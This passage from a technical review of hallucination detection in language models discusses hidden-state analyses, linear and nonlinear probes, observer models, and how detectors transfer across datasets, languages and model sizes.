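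Lazy generation could still be true of some heads, since Llama-2 7B probably contains heads of both kinds. But it was meant to describe how a model as a whole answers. Anyone defending it would have to explain why the same lack of work leaves an answer close to the prompt in one head and far from it in another.

### Correct answers that lose out

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have computed something close to the right one and then chosen a different word. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such cases using PopQA, a set of factual questions built from a database. They gave 500 questions to each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

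For each question a model got wrong, the researchers checked whether the first token of the right answer was readable in the middle layers. They converted the hidden state just before the answer into scores for every token, and compared the right token with up to eight decoys. The decoys were answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about a birthplace. The right token counted as readable if its best score across these layers beat every decoy's best score. With eight decoys, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

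By this method, the right token was readable in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model. A second method, which corrects for differences between layers, gave 33% to 43%, and a trained classifier gave 27% to 31%. The same classifier trained on random labels gave 10% to 15%, close to guessing. But the methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16%. So some wrong answers, though seemingly a minority, follow an internal state that favors the right answer over similar alternatives.

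Ruscio and Thompson then examined how the model chooses its output token. A model scores each token by comparing its last hidden state with a vector for that token, and it fails when a wrong token scores highest. They set the hidden state's component along the right token's vector to its typical size in correct answers. This gave the right token the highest score in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random edit of the same size.

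This result is limited because the edit requires knowing the right answer and directly raises that answer's score. It shows how large the shortfall was, but not what caused it. The edit also fixed only the beginning of the answer, and the full answer was correct in just 30% to 38% of failures. Readable failures were no easier to fix than others. When Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one where the right answer had lost by a similar margin, the edit worked less often for the readable one in all eight models, although the difference was clear in only five.

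Their experiment with prompt formats is better evidence that the model had the information. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, for example with "Q:" in place of "Question:". They then copied the hidden state from the successful run into the failing run at about three quarters of the model's depth and let the remaining layers run. This made the correct token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 cases per model, but a lack of knowledge cannot explain why a model fails on a question that it answers correctly in another format.

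An earlier version of the paper processed the final hidden state incorrectly and, partly for that reason, divided the models into two types. The current version corrects the processing error, which also affects the study's implications for lazy generation. The right answer is readable in intermediate layers, so a later step may weaken or override it, in which case the model would have failed after doing some of the work. However, PopQA questions come without a passage, so the study concerns recall from memory. Finding out whether a model that answers "six notebooks" had "two" in its middle layers would require repeating the study with passages.

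### Drift towards familiar associations

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, suggest that such failures can occur when associations from training gradually pull the hidden state towards ideas that often occur together but do not fit the prompt. In one of their prompts, the word "river" makes clear that "bank" means a riverbank. In Qwen3-0.6B, the state just before the answer was closest to words such as "river" and "water" at layer 15, but to words such as "money" and "finance" by layers 23 and 27. The model then answered as if the prompt were about a financial bank. In another example, a model was given a description of the little-known entrepreneur Elon Ganor and identified him as Elon Musk.

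Bhatia and colleagues track this drift with a contextual alignment score. For a hidden state $h$, a set $C$ of words that fit the intended meaning and a set $N$ of words that fit the competing one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{\sum_{v \in C} |\cos(h, u_v)|}{\sum_{v \in C} |\cos(h, u_v)| + \sum_{v \in N} |\cos(h, u_v)|},$$

where $u_v$ is the vector that the model uses to score the word $v$. If the cosine is 0.3 for "river" and 0.1 for "money", the score is 0.75. Because the formula ignores signs, a cosine of −0.3 for "river" would give the same score, even though the state would then point away from "river".

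At the last layer, the correlation between this score and the hallucination rate was −0.863, in tests of four small models (135 million to about 1 billion parameters) on 750 short prompts each. The correlation is high partly because the score uses the same word vectors that a model compares with its last hidden state to choose its next word. If that state is more closely aligned with "money" than with "river", an answer about money is almost guaranteed. The score would be better evidence for drift if it predicted errors from the middle layers, before the answer was fixed.

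It is also unclear what each data point in the correlation represents. Bhatia and colleagues describe it as a single example, but a single answer is either hallucinated or not, so it has no hallucination rate. If they averaged over groups of examples, the correlation would probably be weaker for individual answers.

The layer-by-layer examples are more informative, although they are only illustrations. They suggest that a hallucination can be superficial without being a rephrasing. Following a familiar association is a shortcut, like the shortcut paths described earlier for facts supplied as lists, but it leads away from the meaning of the prompt. Shallow processing and closeness to the context therefore need not go together, contrary to the assumption behind lazy generation.

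### Measuring reasoning in hidden states

Testing whether hallucinations involve too little reasoning requires a measure of reasoning. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, propose to separate it from the rest of the hidden state. They start from the unembedding matrix $W$, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds directions $v_i$ that $W$ amplifies by different factors $\sigma_i$. If a hidden state $h$ has the component $a_i$ along each of these directions, then

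$$W h = \sum_i \sigma_i a_i u_i ,$$

where each $u_i$ is a fixed pattern of token scores. A component with a very small $\sigma_i$ has almost no effect on the next token.

Hu and colleagues call the 95% of directions with the largest factors the semantic subspace and the remaining 5% the reasoning subspace. They argue that the model needs the semantic subspace to express its answer, so the reasoning subspace must contain the intermediate steps that led to it. They then trained a small neural network to detect hallucinations from the components in the reasoning subspace. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93 across four datasets and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On TyDiQA, the only dataset that supplies a passage, it was 0.88 and 0.87.

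On two of the datasets, the selected directions gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.89, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for random directions. Some of the difference between correct and hallucinated answers therefore lies in parts of the hidden state that hardly affect the next word.

But the method does not show that these parts contain reasoning. Hu and colleagues define them by their small effect on the output, so they could equally contain the model's uncertainty or information it keeps for later tokens. The detector could also have done well by recognizing hard questions, since the test included some that the model had never answered correctly in ten attempts. HARP is thus evidence that hallucinated answers differ internally, but not that they involve less reasoning.

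### Errors in longer chains of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can see where it goes wrong. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a hallucination in such a text is a state that builds up rather than a single event. They treated each sentence as one step and had Claude 4.5 give it two labels. The step label records whether the sentence introduces something wrong or unsupported, and the prefix label records whether errors dominate the reasoning so far.

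Many hallucinated statements follow sensibly from an earlier mistake. Suppose a model writes, "Six weeks after 3 May is 3 July. So the exhibition ends in July." The first sentence is wrong. The second follows from it and introduces no new error, but it still belongs to a hallucinated chain. For Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of steps introduced an error, but 59% belonged to a chain that errors already dominated. For a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, the figures were 14% and 28%.

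Classifiers trained on the hidden states detected faulty steps with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for the DeepSeek model. They also used the hidden states at the last step to predict whether the whole chain was hallucinated, with AUROCs of 0.73, 0.81 and 0.92 for the same models, respectively.

Lu and colleagues also observed that the prefix score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several correct steps. They interpret this pattern as a property of hallucination, but the training may have contributed to it. Training penalized the prefix score for being lower than the step score but not for being higher, so the prefix score should rise after errors faster than it falls after corrections. The evidence for the pattern also comes mainly from a few example chains.

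Even so, these chains are hard to reconcile with a general claim that models do little work when they hallucinate. The chains average 18 to 32 steps, depending on the model, and 48% to 73% of them end in a hallucinated answer. Much of this work is wasted because it starts from a false premise.

### Training for more reasoning

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that training a model to reason more increased one type of error, tool hallucination. If too little reasoning caused hallucination, this training should have reduced it. Many models can call outside tools, such as a clock or a search engine. The researchers wrote requests that require a particular tool, such as asking for the current time in a village, and then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the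 weather. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one instead of saying that it could not help.

The table shows the percentage of hallucinated responses. Each row compares a version of a model that does less explicit reasoning with one that does more.

| | No tool: less reasoning | No tool: more reasoning | Irrelevant tool: less reasoning | Irrelevant tool: more reasoning |
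|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to use tools without or with a thinking step | 41.4 | 90.2 | 63.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard or trained on a reasoning model's outputs | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard or trained on a reasoning model's outputs | 62.5 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off or on | 4.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode off or on | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |

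The top row is the most carefully controlled comparison. Both versions of Qwen2.5-7B were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, using the same data and rewards. Only one had to write out its thinking before it acted. Before this training, the model hallucinated in 34.8% and 54.7% of responses, so training without the thinking step raised the rates only moderately.

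But the version with the thinking step also ended up better at using tools. On separate tasks where the right tools were available, it earned an average reward of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the other version. It may have hallucinated more because it had learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns reward. Yin and colleagues partly answered this objection by training the model only on mathematics problems, which involve no tools, and finding that tool hallucination still increased.

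Switching on thinking mode in an already trained model had smaller effects. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more responses in a test of 296 requests.

These results are evidence against the view that more reasoning means less hallucination. They are much weaker evidence about what happens inside a model during a single hallucinated answer. A model can write a long plan for using a tool without checking whether the tool exists, so a longer text may still leave out relevant reasoning. Inventing a tool is also different from misreading a passage, and Yin and colleagues did not test answers based on a supplied text. They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why training for reasoning has this effect.

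Their measurements of activations fit the idea of a gradual build-up, because correct and hallucinated responses differed little in any single layer's output but more in the residual stream, which adds those outputs together. They trained linear classifiers to separate the two kinds of response, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. In the later layers, the classifiers were right more than 64% of the time when they used the residual stream, but only about 52% of the time on average with the output of an attention layer and 54% with that of a feed-forward layer.

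### A test with four kinds of answer

Lazy generation and its rivals are difficult to compare because the studies used different models, tasks and measurements. A single experiment could separate them if it varied copying and support independently. The museum passage is enough for a basic version, since its exhibition opens on 3 May and ends six weeks later, in June. A researcher can ask in which month it opens or in which month it ends, and pair each question with "May" or "June":

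- **Copied and supported:** it opens in May.
- **Derived and supported:** it ends in June.
- **Copied and unsupported:** it ends in May.
- **Derived and unsupported:** it opens in June.

"May" appears in the passage, but "June" has to be calculated. Each month is the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to the other, so a reader cannot tell from the wording of an answer whether the passage supports it.

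For the distance measurements, the researcher would use teacher forcing with a fixed reply, such as "May is when that happens, according to the passage." The month should come first because, if it came last, almost all of the reply's activations would be the same for both months. The reply must also be longer than one word because the unbiased estimate of the MMD needs at least two response tokens.

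The state just before the answer is the same whichever reply the researcher adds, so measuring it requires a different procedure. To test drift and selection, the researcher has to let the model answer freely and then sort its answers into the four groups. The idea of a build-up applies only if the model also writes out its steps.

The predictions are:

| | Opens in May (copied, supported) | Ends in June (derived, supported) | Ends in May (copied, unsupported) | Opens in June (derived, unsupported) |
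|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy generation: distance from the passage | small | large | small | large |
| Departure from the context: distance from the passage | small | small | large | large |
| Drift: alignment with the right month across layers | stays high | stays high | falls | falls |
| Selection: right month in the middle layers | readable, then chosen | readable, then chosen | June often readable, but May wins | May often readable, but June wins |
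| HARP: components with little effect on the output | grounded pattern | grounded pattern | hallucinated pattern | hallucinated pattern |
| Build-up: prefix score over the written steps | stays low | stays low | rises at the first error and stays high | rises at the first error and stays high |

The row for lazy generation follows from its proposed mechanism, in which transforming the context increases the distance, whether or not the context supports the answer. The prediction that hallucinated answers are closer overall therefore also depends on most hallucinated answers being copied and most grounded ones derived. Suppose copied answers have a distance of 1 and derived answers a distance of 3. If 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of grounded answers are copied, the averages are 1.4 and 2.6, so hallucinated answers are closer. If the percentages are reversed, as they might be for SQuAD,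 hallucinated answers are further away, even though the mechanism is the same. The researcher would also have to count how often the model's own answers fall into each group.

To find the effect of support on distance, one takes the average for the two unsupported answers and subtracts the average for the two supported ones:

$$\frac{D(\text{ends, May}) + D(\text{opens, June})}{2} - \frac{D(\text{opens, May}) + D(\text{ends, June})}{2}.$$

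Each question and each month appears once on each side, so any general difference between the questions or between the months cancels out. With the distances in the example, lazy generation gives (1 + 3)/2 − (1 + 3)/2 = 0. Departure from the context might instead give unsupported answers a distance of 3 and supported answers a distance of 1, for a result of 2.

The effect of derivation is the average for "June" minus the average for "May". This result also includes differences between the two words themselves, so the researcher would need many passages with different dates, in which each month is sometimes copied and sometimes derived. The same comparison would test HARP's label for its weak directions. If they contain reasoning, they should also distinguish "ends in June" from "opens in May", because only "ends in June" needs a calculation.

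The most informative case for testing the "too little reasoning" view is a model that says the exhibition ends in May instead of June. If "June" was never readable in its middle layers, the model probably did not do the calculation and fell back on a date from the passage, which would be close to what lazy generation describes. If "June" was readable but then lost to "May", the model had done the calculation and failed afterwards. Drift would be the more likely cause if such errors became more common when the model strongly associates the wrong month with the event, such as December for a Christmas market that ends in January.

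## How well can a classifier read grounding from hidden states, and does it transfer?

A probe learns from labeled examples, whereas the measures described so far start from an idea of what should differ, such as the distance from the prompt or the pattern of attention. The probe can use any difference in the hidden states that separates hallucinated answers from grounded ones, so a high score shows that a difference exists but doesn't identify it.

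### Training a linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the values in a hidden state and turns it into a probability that the answer is hallucinated:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ contains one weight for each of its values, and $b$ is a constant. The classifier is a logistic regression, and training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to bring $p$ close to 1 for hallucinated answers and close to 0 for grounded ones.

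Suppose a hidden state had only two values, and training produced $\mathbf{w} = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. A hallucinated answer at (2, 1) has a sum of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of hallucination of 0.88. A grounded answer at (1, 2) has a sum of 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which gives 0.27. An answer at (2, 4) has the same sum, so it also gets 0.27. If the average vector of the prompt were (0, 0), the answers at (2, 1) and (1, 2) would be the same distance from it. A probe can therefore distinguish hallucinated answers from grounded ones even when both are equally far from the prompt.

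Probes tend to work best on hidden states from the middle layers. Some use only the last token of the answer, some average over all its tokens, and others score each token separately. The labels can come from people, from another model, or from errors the researchers planted.

A probe must be tested on answers it did not see in training. A linear probe for Llama-2 7B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, enough to memorize much of a small training set. CH-Wang and colleagues used 70% of their data for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (*Grounding Probes*, 2026) found that an unrestricted probe's AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training answers than on the test answers. Compressing each averaged hidden state to 512 values before training reduced this gap to between 0.009 and 0.013.

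A detector's score also depends on how answers are divided between training and testing. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, collected ten answers to each question. If some of the ten are used for training and others for testing, a detector can do well by recognizing questions that the model usually gets wrong. According to Sharma and colleagues, the released code for HARP, the "reasoning subspace" detector described earlier, splits the answers this way. When they kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split, HARP's AUROC on TyDiQA was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B, below the published 0.88 and 0.87.

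### Span labels and planted errors

An early study by CH-Wang and colleagues (2023) tested probes on answers written from a source text. Llama-2 13B summarized news articles, continued conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest stretches of text that would have to change to make each response grounded. In "Six notebooks that Curie kept in Paris", they would mark only "Six" if the number were the only unsupported part. A token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators marked it.

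Their best probe computed a learned weighted average of the response's hidden states at each layer and combined the results from all layers. The table shows its F1 scores for identifying responses that contained a hallucination. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that were hallucinated with the share of hallucinated responses that the method flagged.

| | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
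|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a hallucination | 28% | 70% | 54% |
| Random guessing | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Best other automatic method | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Expert annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Unlike AUROC, F1 rises with the share of hallucinated responses, which is why guessing reaches 0.79 on dialogue. The probe also scored higher than an expert who checked the same responses, but the labels came from three other annotators and the probe was trained on many of their decisions, so the result does not show that it judges support better than a person. In finding the exact spans, the probe scored higher than the expert on summaries (0.55 against 0.40), the same on restaurant descriptions (0.56) and slightly worse on dialogue (0.81 against 0.84).

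Baseless additions were easier to detect than contradictions at every layer, so a probe of this kind would probably do better on the Nobel answer than on "six notebooks".

CH-Wang and colleagues then compared hallucinations that the model had produced with errors that they had planted:

| Training data | Test data | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
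| Planted | Model's own | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Model's own | Planted | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Planted | Planted | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Probes trained and tested on planted errors did best, with scores of up to 0.99. But on the model's own restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on planted errors did no better than guessing (0.71), and on dialogue it did only slightly better (0.83 against 0.79). High scores on planted errors therefore don't reliably predict performance on real ones. The score of 0.17 comes from summaries that people wrote and then edited to contain errors, so the probe may partly respond to who wrote the text.

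Transfer between tasks was also uneven. On summaries, probes trained on dialogue and restaurant descriptions had F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.65, close to the 0.70 of a comparable probe trained on summaries. On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on dialogue did no better than guessing, and the one trained on summaries scored 0.06. The 0.06 may exaggerate the failure, because F1 depends on a cut-off. A probe trained on summaries, most of which are grounded, could rank the restaurant descriptions correctly and still place nearly all of them below the cut-off.

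In another test, the researchers ran Llama-2 13B's responses through the 7B and 70B versions and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. Detection did not differ significantly between the three sizes, so the signal was also present in models that had not written the text.

### Observers

The main design of a 2025 experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models used an observer model, which processes a source and a finished text but writes nothing. A linear probe used the observer's residual stream at one layer. The researchers took news articles with summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and replaced one sentence of each summary with one written by GPT-4.1-mini. Some replacements contained only supported information, and others contained an invented detail. They also created ContraTales, a set of 2,000 stories that tests for logical contradictions.

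The probe's F1 was 5 to 27 points higher than that of the alternatives, which included word overlap, a check of names, sentence similarity and Lookback Lens. The probe worked well across a wide range of middle layers in Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

With the 9B model, a probe trained on one news dataset lost little accuracy on the other, whereas the F1 of word overlap fell from 0.78 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.42 on XSum. This transfer is fairly easy because GPT-4.1-mini followed the same instructions to invent the details in both datasets. The attention heads selected for TOHA also transferred best between two collections of news summaries.

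The researchers applied a probe to a million passages of ordinary text. The passages it rated most grounded were full of repeated phrases, quotations and formulaic language, while those it rated least grounded had nothing obvious in common. The probe's direction may therefore partly track how much a text repeats what came before it, which would fit the idea that hallucinated answers depart from the context.

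The researchers also estimated how much each part of the 9B model contributed to the score of a probe at layer 10. On all three datasets, the feed-forward blocks in layers 7 and 8 raised the score, and the one in layer 9 lowered it. The attention heads had no consistent pattern.

Training the observers on 1,000 correct ContraTales stories and no hallucinated ones raised the 9B model's F1 from 0.75 to 0.89. This may be because adapting to coherent stories made contradictions more unexpected for the model.

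To test whether the direction affects what a model writes, the researchers added it to the activations of Gemma-2 2B at layer 10, once, at the start of a news summary. They varied the strength and sign of the added vector, generated 128 summaries for each setting, and had GPT-4.1 judge them. The strongest push toward hallucination gave a hallucination rate of 0.86 and a repetition rate below 0.05. The strongest push the other way gave a hallucination rate of 0.35 and a repetition rate of 0.84.

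The direction therefore influences the output, which a correlation alone could not have shown. But the low hallucination rate came with very repetitive summaries. Repetitive text makes few claims that could be wrong, so the push may not have made the model use the article more carefully.

### What an observer's signal means

When one model scores another's answers, as in LUMINA, the scoring model's signal has to come from comparing the finished answer with the source or from features of the answer itself, such as its style. If the answering model computes "two" in its middle layers, then loses it and writes "six notebooks", the scoring model's activations cannot show that the answering model had computed "two".

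A model that writes an answer also processes it, so a probe on the writer's hidden states could be using the same information as a probe on an observer, a model that only reads the answer. A successful probe on the writer is therefore weak evidence that the model had some internal sign of its own mistake. The evidence would be stronger if the probe worked clearly better on the writer than on an observer of similar ability, given the same answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) compares writers and observers on TriviaQA, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 12B. Using the writer's hidden states did help, but the size of the probed model seemed to matter more than whether it had written the answer. This test covered recall from memory, so the relative importance of size and authorship could differ for answers based on a passage.

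The best evidence on supplied texts comes from Rathmayr and colleagues, who used human labels. The Gemma-2 experiment had already probed a separate model, though they present the idea as new. They trained probes on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tested them on 2,700 others, using four observer models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The AUROC ranged from 0.879 for the 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

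These figures pool six generators, which can raise an AUROC just as pooling tasks can. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its RAGTruth responses and some weaker models in more than half, so a probe scores higher if it can detect which model wrote a response. But this is unlikely to explain most of the result, because leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02.

Within single tasks, the probes' AUROC was 0.858 to 0.870 for questions and 0.770 to 0.838 for summaries. The prompt–response distance of Oblovatny and colleagues reached at most 0.69 on RAGTruth questions and 0.60 on summaries. Hidden states seem to contain much more information about grounding than the distance captures, although the two studies used different sets of responses and the probes had far more labeled examples. Some of the probes' success on questions may come from length, which had an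 AUROC of 0.712 on its own.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer model whether any part of the response was unsupported. The probability of "yes" gave an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. They conclude that the hidden state contains information that the model's answer does not reflect. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on 15,090 labels, while the prompted model received none. LettuceDetect, a small text classifier trained on the same labels, reached 0.864. Probes on much larger models scored only 0.015 to 0.030 higher.

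### Simple and complex probes

How complex a probe needs to be depends on how the hidden states of hallucinated and correct answers differ. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that the difference is mainly a shift of the average hidden state in one direction. They used teacher forcing to run pairs of correct and hallucinated answers from three datasets through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and recorded the hidden state at the last token.

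Scoring answers only by their position along the line between the two group averages gave an AUROC of 0.834. A logistic regression on the full hidden state reached 0.952, and none of twelve more complex alternatives did better. Removing the direction of the shift lowered the AUROC to 0.499.

The drop to 0.499 is less informative than it seems. When two groups have the same average, the best logistic regression gives every value a weight of zero, so it cannot separate the groups even if they differ in other ways. The comparison with the twelve alternatives is better evidence that a simple probe is enough, at least for pairs of finished answers.

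The result also helps explain why probes do better than distances. The direction of the shift accounted for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states, so a distance that weights all coordinates equally could easily miss the shift. A probe can put most of its weight on that direction.

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, found that complex probes did better. Llama-2 7B answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage cannot answer. The researchers used two kinds of automatic label:

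- The first compared the response with the reference answers, by wording and then by meaning. If the passage had no answer, it checked whether the model had declined to give one.
- The second came from Mistral-7B, which judged whether the passage supported the response.

The probes were trained on Mistral's verdicts on about 10,500 responses. These verdicts are called weak labels because nobody checked them individually. On 5,000 other responses, the simplest probe, which averaged the hidden states over all layers and tokens, had an AUROC of 0.744. The best probe, a small transformer that processed each layer and then combined them, reached 0.858.

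This does not contradict Lee and colleagues, because the simplest probe blended all 32 layers and the researchers did not test a linear probe on a single good layer. The scores measure agreement with Mistral's verdicts, including any consistent mistakes. The probes may also have learned to recognize unanswerable questions, where any specific answer is a hallucination. That would be useful, but it is different from checking an answer against the passage.

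Sharma and colleagues compressed hidden states across layers and tokens without using labels. Their method, LOTUS, works as follows:

1. For each of nine middle layers and each coordinate of the hidden state, record the highest value over the answer's tokens, along with the 95th and 5th percentiles. Record the same percentiles for the change from one layer to the next.
2. Arrange each kind of summary as a table $X$ with one row per layer and one column per feature.
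3. Find a few combinations of layers, $U_L$, and of features, $U_F$, that preserve as much of the variation across all training answers as possible. Then compute the smaller table $G = U_L^{\top} X\, U_F$.
4. Join the smaller tables and train a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees.

For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces about 176,000 numbers per answer to 896. TyDiQA-GP is the only one of the four test sets that supplies a passage. On it, LOTUS had an AUROC of 0.879 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.825 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.828 and 0.794 for the best competing method.

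When Sharma and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the AUROCs were 0.881 and 0.813, so LOTUS does more than recognize difficult questions or passages. However, the labels are based on whether an answer resembles the reference answer, which only approximates whether the passage supports it.

They also found that hallucinated answers varied along more directions than correct ones in Qwen2.5-7B on TyDiQA-GP. The effective number of directions was 1.52 to 1.60 times as high, even when the researchers took one correct and one hallucinated answer from each question. Correct answers seem to resemble one another more than hallucinated answers do, which an average distance from the prompt would not necessarily reflect.

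### Transfer between datasets

Lee and colleagues found that hallucinations shift the hidden state in nearly perpendicular directions on different datasets, so a probe aligned with one dataset's shift would hardly respond to another's. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random results for linear probes and leading detectors outside their training data, even between similar question-answering tasks.

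In *HaluNet* (2025), training on all the datasets together was usually the most stable choice. The best single dataset to train on depended on both the test set and the model, and transfer from SQuAD to another dataset could differ from transfer in the opposite direction.

A probe can also use features that are less tied to particular directions. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) computes one number per layer, averaged over tokens, for how well the change in a token's hidden state matches the tokens it attends to. A poor match suggests that the feed-forward layer, and so perhaps stored knowledge, contributed more to the change. With these numbers alone, a small network reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 on SQuAD for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stayed at or above 0.66 on datasets it had not trained on. The numbers lose detail, but the network transferred better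 than two detectors that use the hidden states themselves.

### Transfer between languages and models

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested transfer between English and Arabic with similar features. For each of six models, they trained a small neural network on token-probability statistics and measures of how much the hidden states and attention change between layers. The questions came from TruthfulQA, in English and in Arabic translation, and from HalluScore, a separate Arabic set that also covers culture, religion and mathematics. None of the questions came with a passage, so GPT-4o's labels record whether an answer is true, not whether a context supports it.

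The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and test data. "English" and "Arabic" refer to the two versions of TruthfulQA.

| Training → test | ALLaM-7B | SILMA-9B | Phi-4-mini | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Arabic → Arabic | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| HalluScore → HalluScore | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
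| English → Arabic | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Arabic → English | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Arabic → HalluScore | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| HalluScore → Arabic | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| English → HalluScore | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HalluScore → English | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

How well a classifier transferred between English and Arabic depended strongly on the model. With Phi-4-mini, it lost almost no performance in either direction. With Aya, it kept most of its performance from English to Arabic but little from Arabic to English. In ALLaM and SILMA, both optimized for Arabic, the signal mostly disappeared, and in SILMA it was weakly reversed. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models represent the two languages more similarly.

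Even the successful cases needed a set of unlabeled answers in the test language. The features have different ranges in English and Arabic, so the researchers used these answers to rescale each language's features separately.

The HalluScore results are less certain than they appear in the table. For Phi-4-mini, the detector had an F1 of 0.9777 in all six training runs. A detector that labeled every answer as hallucinated would get this score if 197 of the 206 test answers were hallucinated and only nine were correct. The same calculation gives 12 correct answers for Aya and 16 for SILMA. With nine correct answers, an AUROC of 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.09, so Phi-4-mini's apparent gain from training on Arabic TruthfulQA could be due to chance.

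Hidden-state features were generally the most useful when training and test data were in the same language. When the languages differed, the detector relied on all three kinds of feature about equally, and none was very informative.

This kind of detector also cannot transfer directly between models, because the number of features depends on the number of layers. LOTUS avoids this by producing 896 features for every model, but the features still mean different things in different models. When Sharma and colleagues applied a detector trained on Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on TyDiQA-GP was 0.49. In the other direction, it was 0.44.

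A linear mapping from one model's features to the other's, learned from unlabeled pairs of responses, raised the AUROC to 0.77 and 0.82, compared with 0.82 and 0.88 for detectors trained directly on the target model. The two models therefore appear to hold similar information in different coordinates. Using the same observer for every generator removes the need for a mapping, because the coordinates stay the same.

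### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The signal may be missing in models below a certain size. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports no measurable signal in three models with fewer than about 400 million parameters.

Among larger models, the effect of size depends on the test. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a hidden-state detector called DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.81 on TruthfulQA for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.59 for Gemma 3 4B. On HaluBench, whose questions come with passages, size made no clear difference across twelve models. CH-Wang et al. and Rathmayr et al. also found only small differences between model sizes. A larger model knows more facts, which should help it recognize false answers to TruthfulQA, but comparing an answer with a passage requires less stored knowledge.

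None of these studies includes hidden states from the leading closed models, which only their developers can record. An observer can still check these models' answers, but detection is harder to use on them because they hallucinate less often. Rathmayr and colleagues found that their probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 at the standard cut-off for the two generators that hallucinated in about 10% of their responses. They did not test whether a probe trained on RAGTruth's older answers can detect errors in answers from 2026 models.

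## Do the differences reflect grounding, or how the test answers were written?

Suppose a researcher builds a test set from the museum passage and thousands like it. The grounded answers are short, such as "Two notebooks." The researcher gets the hallucinated answers by prompting a language model for something plausible but wrong, such as "The exhibition displays six notebooks that Curie kept in Paris, along with several of her original laboratory instruments." The researcher then runs both kinds of answer through Llama-2 7B by teacher forcing and trains a probe on the hidden states.

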